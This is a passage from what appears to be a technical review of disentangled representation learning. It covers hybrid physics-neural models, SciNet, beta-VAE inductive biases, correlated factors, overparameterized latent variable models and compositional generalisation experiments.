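An added correction is simple to penalize, but other designs combine the equation and the network in more complicated ways. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) points out that their order matters. A network applied after the equation can override the equation's output, whereas an equation applied after the network always affects the result. Even then, a flexible network might compensate for a wrong parameter by changing what it passes to the equation.

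*Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) instead restricts the network so that it cannot reproduce the equation. Under the stricter of its two conditions, adding the network leaves the best-fitting physical parameter unchanged, so the parameter keeps any error it had when the equation was fitted alone. This condition is also hard to meet with general-purpose networks.

Takeishi looks for a method that works with any design. The idea is that with a wrong frequency, the network would need very finely tuned weights to fit the data, so small changes to them would greatly increase the loss. Each training step therefore finds a small change ε to the network's weights φ that makes the loss worse, and uses the gradient at that point to update the model. This approximately minimises

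max L(ω, φ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ limits the size of the change. The method leaves ω itself unperturbed, because a loss that hardly changes with ω would mean that the data cannot determine it. Takeishi reports that this improved parameter estimates, but acknowledges that the underlying idea need not hold for every problem.

Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, address the problem that the equation does not prevent the latent units feeding the neural network from mixing friction with the external force. They give the model several other recordings of the same pendulum with different starting positions. The model uses these to predict the distribution of the network's latent values, much as nonlinear ICA uses an extra observed variable.

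They prove that this identifies the network's factors up to linear mixing if the data come from enough different systems. The equation omitted three of the simulated pendulum's parameters: the friction and the strength and frequency of the external force. Each has a Gaussian distribution with two adjustable quantities, so the theorem requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 sufficiently different systems. In the experiment, the correlation score passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off with eight.

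| Model | Error in ω (mean square) | Correlation score | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APHYNITY with an encoder | 0.070 | 0.79 | 0.052 | 2.37 |
| Physics-integrated VAE | 0.041 | 0.59 | 0.027 | 1.74 |
| With other recordings | 0.016 | 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.069 |

The prediction error measures how accurately the inferred factors predict the same pendulum's motion from a new starting position. The physics-integrated VAE had the best reconstructions but predicted new motions badly, so this test can detect a mistake that doesn't show up in the reconstructions. It also doesn't require the true parameter values. The correlation score allows for linear mixing, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that each unit encodes one parameter.

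On videos of a real double pendulum, the models again reconstructed the input about equally well, but the two older methods had prediction errors two to three orders of magnitude larger than their reconstruction errors. Nobody knew which clips shared the same parameters, so Ye and colleagues used the seven preceding clips as the extra recordings. The method cannot work without such a grouping.

*Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (Singh, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for training. It matches the change between neighbouring measurements instead of running a solver, and reports predictions at least as good as those of earlier methods. Yin and colleagues had warned against a similar shortcut, because small errors in estimated rates of change can grow rapidly when a solver later uses them to predict a trajectory.

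McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, study networks trained to satisfy a given equation. They write the amount by which a network violates its equation as A − νB, where ν is a coefficient, and estimate the coefficient that best fits the trained network:

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB.

For an equation describing fluid flow, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correctly specified networks. It detected every coefficient that was off by 2% and, after training had converged, two thirds of those off by 1%. The estimate requires no measurements, so it can show that a network was trained with an unintended coefficient, but not whether the intended coefficient describes the real system.

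### Questions instead of equations

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues wanted a network to find physical variables without being given an equation. Their network, SciNet, compresses observations into latent values, then uses these to answer a question. For a damped pendulum, the observations are its past positions and the question is where it will be at a given later time. After training, one unit encoded the frequency and another the damping, while the spare units stayed inactive.

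The questions given to SciNet's decoder determine what information the latent values must contain, but not how the units divide it. A pendulum's later position depends on both its frequency and its damping, so the decoder could answer equally well if each unit mixed the two. SciNet relies on a VAE penalty to separate the factors, and assumes that they vary independently in the training data. Locatello and colleagues prove that independence alone cannot guarantee this separation. Iten and colleagues leave correlated factors for later work.

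In another experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict their future directions. Its latent values could change only by a constant amount at each time step. SciNet learned to use angles measured from the Sun, as Copernicus had, but each unit held a linear combination of the angles of Earth and Mars. In the simulation, both planets moved at constant speed on circular orbits, so every such combination also changed by a constant amount. The restriction therefore led SciNet to a simpler description of the motion but could not give each planet its own unit.

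SciNet can also estimate how many numbers are needed to describe a system. When it predicted measurements on qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) in pure states, its error stopped falling at two latent units for one qubit and six for two qubits, the same numbers of parameters that quantum theory uses.

### Experiments that depend on different factors

Questions can separate factors if different questions require different factors. Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for experiments, which they call actions, in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*. Suppose one experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, mg, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, qE. The first result depends only on the mass m and the second only on the charge q. If one unit held m and another held m + q, predicting the second result would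 require both units, although a single unit holding q would be enough.

They prove that codes without such waste separate the factors according to which experiments depend on them. The theorem requires that each experiment's result determine the latent values used to predict it, that the latent values can vary freely, and that the set of latent values is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A more general version relaxes the convexity requirement.

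The available experiments limit what the method can separate. If researchers could measure gravity alone or both forces together, but never the electric force alone, the code with m and m + q would no longer be wasteful, although it would isolate only the mass and not the charge. Factors that always affect the same experiments can also remain mixed.

VAIR is a VAE with two encoders. One takes the observations as input and sets the mean of each latent unit, while the other takes the chosen experiment and sets how much noise each unit has. The VAE loss favours noise wherever the decoder does not need precise values, so a unit becomes noisy for experiments that do not depend on it. The observations must determine all the factors. They must also not reveal which experiment the model has to predict, or the first encoder could form a different code for each experiment.

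In the particle test, one experiment hit a charged particle with a heavier object and the other placed it in an electric field. VAIR learned one unit for the mass and another for the charge divided by the mass, q/m. This ratio is a reasonable factor to learn, because it alone determines how the particle accelerates in the field. Learning a unit for the charge itself would require a different experiment.

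Muñoz-Gil and colleagues then added a magnetic field that the researcher could not switch off. Both experiments now depended on mass and charge, and with a strong field each latent unit encoded a mixture of the two. The model could still predict the trajectories from these mixtures, so prediction did not require separating the factors.

In the quantum test, VAIR received the probabilities of 75 random measurement outcomes on two qubits and had to predict the results of other measurements. The states could be pure or mixed, so describing one generally takes 15 numbers. VAIR learned 15 units, each active for only one of the measurements it had to predict. Together, the units formed a standard description of two qubits, but Muñoz-Gil and colleagues note that a different set of measurements would have produced different units.

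## Experiments that change the generating process and keep the network

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues kept the network the same in their particle test but changed the process that generated its data by switching on a magnetic field. Such tests are less common than tests on data that suit the method, but they are a good way to find out what a method depends on. If the units stop matching the factors after the change, the match must have depended on some feature of the old data.

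### A faint pattern added to every picture

β-VAEs often separate the factors of dSprites and 3D-Shapes fairly well, although independence alone cannot explain this. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, trace it to the noise that a VAE adds to each latent value before decoding. Suppose the noise in unit j has variance σⱼ², and a change of 1 in that unit changes the image by an amount dⱼ. With two units, the noise adds about

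σ₁²d₁² + σ₂²d₂²

to the reconstruction error. Smaller noise would reduce this error but increase the divergence term. For a given divergence, the product σ₁²σ₂² is roughly fixed.

For example, that product could be 0.0001, with position and colour changing the image of the coloured square in perpendicular directions, position by 3 and colour by 1. With one unit for each factor, the best noise variances are 0.0033 for position and 0.03 for colour, and the error is 0.06. In the rotated code, each unit has d² = (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the best variance is 0.01 for both, and the error is 0.10. Training therefore favours separate units. If position and colour had equally large effects, the two codes would have the same error and training would favour neither.

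For linear models, Zietlow and colleagues prove that the preference selects the same axes as principal component analysis, which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. In a nonlinear VAE, they argue less formally, the choice depends on variation among similar images. A faint pattern could therefore reverse it without changing the overall look of the data. They built such a pattern as follows:

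1. Train a β-VAE several times, and keep the runs with the highest and lowest mutual information gap.
2. Freeze both encoders, so that each picture keeps one disentangled code and one entangled code.
3. Train another network to turn the true factors into a faint pattern. Adding the pattern to the picture should make it easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one.
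4. Add the patterns to the whole data set, and train new models on it from scratch.

The factors stay the same, and no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D-Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average mutual information gap over ten seeds. For the noise columns, random noise of the same maximum strength replaced the pattern.

| Model | dSprites: original | Pattern | Noise | 3D-Shapes: original | Pattern | Noise |
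|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D-Shapes, the pattern cut every VAE's score by more than half, while random noise did not lower the scores. The dSprites results are weaker evidence because the scores fell less, and random noise lowered FactorVAE's score more than the pattern did.

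SlowVAE learns from successive images in which few factors change much. Its score fell despite a proof that its factors are identifiable, so in practice it must have relied partly on the same convenient variance. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also uses image sequences but is not a VAE, and the pattern did not lower its scores. The altered images therefore still contained enough information to separate the factors about as well as before.

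Retuning the penalty strength on 3D-Shapes did not undo the damage, except partly at high strengths, where models began to switch off necessary units. But Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design the pattern to defeat a β-VAE. The experiment shows what structure VAEs depend on, but not how often real photographs have it.

### Factors that rise and fall together

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Frederik Träuble and co-workers changed how often each combination of factors occurred, without changing the images themselves. They made two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, tend to increase together, then trained VAEs with the usual penalties on the resulting data. The study covered 4,260 models.

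Suppose the coloured square's position and colour are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. A code with one unit for each then has a total correlation of −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) = 1.2 bits. In the rotated code, one unit holds the scaled sum, with variance 1.9, and the other holds the scaled difference, with variance 0.1. These units are independent, so their total correlation is zero. A penalty on dependence therefore favours the rotated code, which mixes position and colour, whereas it would be neutral between the two codes if the factors were independent.

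Träuble and co-workers found this kind of mixing in their trained models. When two factors were strongly correlated, changing one latent unit tended to change both, and another unit encoded the remaining difference between them. They point out that this matters for fairness, because a unit that seems to describe a permissible trait could also encode a correlated protected one.

A few labelled images can repair a finished model. The rotated code still contains both factors, since position is (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and colour is (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Regression on the labels can estimate these four weights, and the corrected values then replace the mixed units. This works only if the model has kept both units accurate, and the difference u₁ − u₂ is harder to keep accurate because it varies so little. The other remedy is applied during training and uses pairs of images that share some of their factors.

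### When two factors compete to explain one observation

Factors that are independent in the generating process can become dependent once the data are observed. *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with nested clusters. The process picks one of four large clusters, picks one of four groups at fixed offsets from that cluster's centre, and then draws a point near the group's centre. The model is given the offsets and learns only the centres of the four large clusters.

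A point halfway between two large clusters is equally likely to belong to the right-hand group of the left cluster or the left-hand group of the right cluster. An encoder that treats cluster and group as independent can give each cluster and each of the two groups a probability of ½. But it then gives ¼ to all four combinations, including the left-hand group of the left cluster, which is far from the point. It could instead assign all the probability to one of the two likely combinations. In both cases the model learns the centres from wrong assignments.

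The researchers compared three encoders on the same data, averaging over 20 seeds. They changed the network and kept the generating process, which reverses the usual design but isolates the same mismatch. The encoder that assumed independence reached a log-likelihood of −7.26 per point, against −5.62 for the true centres, and it misplaced the centres in the run they illustrate. The encoder that computed the probability of all 16 combinations exactly reached −5.79. A GFlowNet, a network that builds its answer step by step, chose the cluster first and then the group given that cluster, and reached −5.77. Ten levels of four choices would give about a million combinations, so exact computation soon becomes impractical, while choosing step by step remains possible.

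Ordinary VAE encoders make the same assumption, and Simon and colleagues found that disentanglement fell when they relaxed it. The assumption causes problems when different factors can account for the same observation. Hu and colleagues also tried a step-by-step encoder on handwritten digits, with 16 latent units of eight values each. Their model's negative log-likelihood was 70.7 (lower is better), compared with 80.8 for vector quantization, but training took more computation. They did not test whether the units matched any factors.

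### Too few units, or too many

The experiments so far gave the models about as many units as there were factors. Nobody knows the right number for most real data. Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*, varied it in noisy-OR networks, whose latent units are either on or off. Each active unit tries to switch on the pixels it is connected to, and a pixel stays dark only if every attempt fails:

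P(pixel j is dark) = (1 − lⱼ) × (product of fᵢⱼ over all active units i).

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that unit i fails to switch on pixel j, and lⱼ is the small probability that the pixel lights up by itself. If two active units each fail with probability 0.1, the pixel stays dark about 1% of the time.

One data set had eight shapes on an 8 × 8 grid, each present in a quarter of the images. A second, also with eight factors, came from a model fitted to records of where North American plants grow. A third connected each of eight factors to 24 randomly chosen pixels. The group trained each model size 500 times and counted how many true factors had a closely matching unit.

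| Units in the model | Shapes: factors found | All eight found | Plants: factors found | All eight found | Random: factors found | All eight found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.31 | 29.6% | 4.71 | 0.4% | 2.26 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 7.62 | 73.6% | 6.83 | 45.0% | 4.90 | 17.2% |
| 32 | 7.75 | 79.6% | 6.57 | 38.6% | 7.21 | 53.8% |
| 64 | 7.73 | 77.0% | 7.03 | 55.0% | 7.60 | 68.4% |
| 128 | 7.75 | 75.6% | 7.58 | 77.6% | 7.34 | 52.2% |

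Models with eight units usually missed some of the factors, even though eight were enough to represent them all. Extra units made training more successful, and even sixteen times the true number did little harm.

Most of the spare units ended up unused or as near copies of other units. Copies can arise because two units can together represent one factor. For example, two units that are each on in 13.4% of the images can replace one that is on in 25%, because at least one of the two is on in 25%. Both are on in only 7% of the images that contain the shape, so the data look almost the same. Switching off one copy would remove the shape from only about half of the images that contain it. Buhai and colleagues therefore deleted unused units and all but one of each set of copies. This left exactly eight units in all but 255 of the 6,929 runs that had found every factor.

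Lucky starting weights don't fully explain the benefit. In one successful run with 16 units, several units competed for the same shapes early on, and it was hard to tell which would end up with which. After ten passes through the data, two units still held separate parts of a diamond, and one of them took another 20 passes to learn the whole shape.

To test the effect of having too few units, the group added eight rare factors to the eight shapes, each present in 5% of the images. A model with eight units found only 4.95 of the common shapes on average, and never all eight. With 16 units it found 7.27, and with 32 it found 7.76. The extra units represented the rare factors, often several per unit. The group also randomly flipped every fourth pixel in 10% of the images, so the data no longer came from a noisy-OR process with eight factors. The average number of shapes found rose from 4.40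 with eight units to 5.59 with nine, and in successful runs the extra unit learned the pattern of the flipped pixels. A missing unit can therefore impair how other units represent their factors, much as a missing concept does in a concept bottleneck.

The results were similar for sparse coding, which describes each observation as a sum of a few learned directions. When pairs of true directions were only 10° apart, models with 24 learned directions, the correct number, found all the true ones in 17% of runs, and models with 48 found them all in 88%.

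These are small models with a single layer of factors, except for a test on grammars. The researchers acknowledge that their method for deleting spare units could remove a rare but real factor, because it discards any unit that is active in less than 2% of the data. In larger image models, a factor can spread across the extra units, as Chi and colleagues saw when completeness fell on MPI3D with thirty tokens.

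### Combinations left out of training

Dedicating separate units to each factor should help a network handle new combinations, such as a square on the right after training on squares on the left and hearts on both sides. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Milton Montero and co-workers tested this prediction on VAEs. The models succeeded when a single combination of all the factors was missing from training, because they could interpolate from very similar images. They failed when a whole range of combinations was missing, such as every square in the right half of the picture. A 2021 study of 17 learning methods by Lukas Schott and co-workers also found only moderate success on simple artificial images and less on realistic ones.

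An autoencoder could fail on the new square because the encoder gives it the wrong latent values or because the decoder draws the right values wrongly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, set out to distinguish these explanations. They needed models with very well separated factors, so they trained models to combine two images. Each model received both images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to draw the first image with the shape taken from the second. The models shown in the paper typically had DCI scores above 0.95.

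They then trained models without squares on the right in dSprites, capsules in half of the hues in 3D-Shapes, and cylinders over part of the robot arm's range in MPI3D. The models reconstructed the training images well, but on the missing combinations they usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, for example by drawing an ellipse instead of a square. The error arose in the encoder, which gave the new images latent values close to those of familiar combinations. This shift towards familiar values was smaller on MPI3D than on the other two datasets.

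Two further tests ruled out the decoder as the cause of the failures. In one, the encoder learned to predict the true factor values without a decoder and still misjudged the new combinations. In the other, Montero and colleagues trained a whole model on all the images, then froze its decoder and trained a new encoder without the missing combinations. The failures remained, even though the frozen decoder had learned to draw those combinations.

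Either the encoder or the decoder can fail, depending on what is missing from the training data. That would explain the apparent conflict between this result and that of Leeb and colleagues, whose models drew balls much better after retraining the decoder than after retraining the encoder. Those models had never seen a ball, so the decoder could not have learned what one looks like. The networks in the 2022 experiments had seen squares, just not on the right.

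The models succeeded when the factors in the missing combinations affected different parts of the picture. After training on 3D-Shapes images that never paired one range of floor hues with one range of wall hues, they reproduced the missing pairs correctly. They also handled a new pairing of the robot arm's object with a background colour. The network can learn the floor's colour from the floor's pixels and ignore the wall. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network must learn how they combine. The proof that additive decoders can draw new combinations covers cases like floor and wall, but not shape and position.

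A model with the spatial broadcast decoder, which is designed for positions, gave the right latent values to a circle in the middle of the picture even though its training data had no circles there. It failed in the harder case, where the data contained two shapes and only one of them was missing from the middle. Two other VAEs also failed, one with discrete units for factors such as shape and one based on groups of transformations.

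Every failure in these tests involved shape, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of shared pixels from some special difficulty with shapes. The model with discrete units was meant to address this, but its failure could have had other causes. A more convincing test would use two continuous factors, neither of them shape, that affect the same pixels.

Separate units can still be useful where no combinations are missing. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), Sjoerd van Steenkiste and co-workers trained 360 VAEs and used their latent values as input for 3,600 networks that solved picture puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of pictures with one missing, and the network had to pick the picture that continued a rule, such as the same colour along each row. Networks whose input was more disentangled learned from fewer examples. Locatello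 and colleagues had found no reliable advantage of this kind on the simpler task of predicting the factors themselves. A rule about one factor may benefit more from separate units because the network can compare the same unit across pictures. The puzzles used images like those the VAEs had trained on, so they tested how easily a network can use a good code, not whether the code remains good for new combinations, as Montero's experiments did.

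### A rule for recombining latent values

Changing an architecture every time the data change is laborious. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, propose to put the assumption about the factors into a rule for mixing the latent values of two images. Their encoder produces K blocks per image, and the rule depends on the kind of factor:

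- For attributes such as colour or size, each block of the mixture comes from the same block of one of the two images. The mixture therefore has exactly one value for each attribute.
- For objects, any K of the 2K blocks may form the mixture, since one scene can contain objects from both images in any order.
- For a global attribute together with objects, some blocks follow the attribute rule and the rest follow the object rule.

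A decoder turns the mixture into an image. Besides the usual reconstruction loss, training uses two loss terms that update only the encoder. One uses a diffusion model, trained beforehand on the same data set, to penalise unrealistic mixtures. The other re-encodes the new image and compares the result with the blocks in the mixture, because otherwise the decoder could produce realistic images that didn't depend on them.

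The coloured square shows how mixing can rule out a rotated code. Suppose position and colour each run from −1 to 1. Image A has position 1 and colour 1, and image B has position −1 and colour 1. Their rotated codes are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Combining A's first value with B's second gives (1.41, 1.41), which represents position 0 and colour 2. No image has that colour, so the encoder is penalised. Mixing the true factors always gives a possible image. However, mixing can't rule out a rotated code when the factors are independent, unbounded Gaussians. Mixtures of their rotated codes follow the same distribution as the data, so every mixture is as realistic as a real image.

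With the attribute rule, the method's DCI scores, averaged over ten runs, were 0.837 on 3D-Shapes, 0.365 on Cars3D and 0.458 on MPI3D. These were the highest in the paper's comparison, which did not include EncDiff. In the comparison by Chi and colleagues, EncDiff's scores were higher than these on 3D-Shapes and MPI3D and lower on Cars3D. With the object rule, a predictor identified the shapes of objects in rendered scenes from their blocks 87.0% of the time, about as often as with LSD (87.7%), a model that uses Slot Attention.

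Jung and colleagues also rendered scenes in four artistic styles and used both rules at once. They tested the style block by swapping it between two images with the same content and checking whether the first image took on the style of the second.

| Model | Style transferred | Object shape identified | Object colour identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff, designed for attributes | 0.9% | – | – |
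| LSD, designed for objects | 9.5% | 81.6% | 88.9% |
| L2C, designed for objects | 12.2% | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Both mixing rules | 96.5% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

The older models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing because an image that kept its original style always counted as a failure. L2C still described the objects slightly better, but it could not transfer the style.

The researchers then deliberately applied each rule to the wrong kind of data. The object rule reduced DCI on 3D-Shapes from 0.887 to 0.127, and the attribute rule reduced shape identification in scenes with several objects from 87.0% to 65.2%. The choice of rule therefore strongly affects what the blocks represent. An additive decoder with the same encoder scored only 0.031 on 3D-Shapes, whose images are not sums of separate pictures, one for each factor.

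The claim that one architecture serves every kind of factor needs qualification, because the attribute and object experiments used different encoders, each adapted from earlier work. The test with styles is the best evidence that a single network can separate both kinds of factor. The user must also know in advance what kinds of factors the data contain. Jung and colleagues leave learning the rule from data to future work, and they have no proof that their method recovers the true factors.

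Missing combinations could be a problem here too. If squares never appear on the right in training, the diffusion model, which learns from the same images, may treat a square on the right as unrealistic. The penalty would then push the encoder away from the true factors. A model trained on scenes with two or three objects could also draw scenes with one or four, so the method can sometimes go beyond its training data. But the objects themselves were familiar, and the paper does not report a test in which a whole range of shapes and positions was missing.
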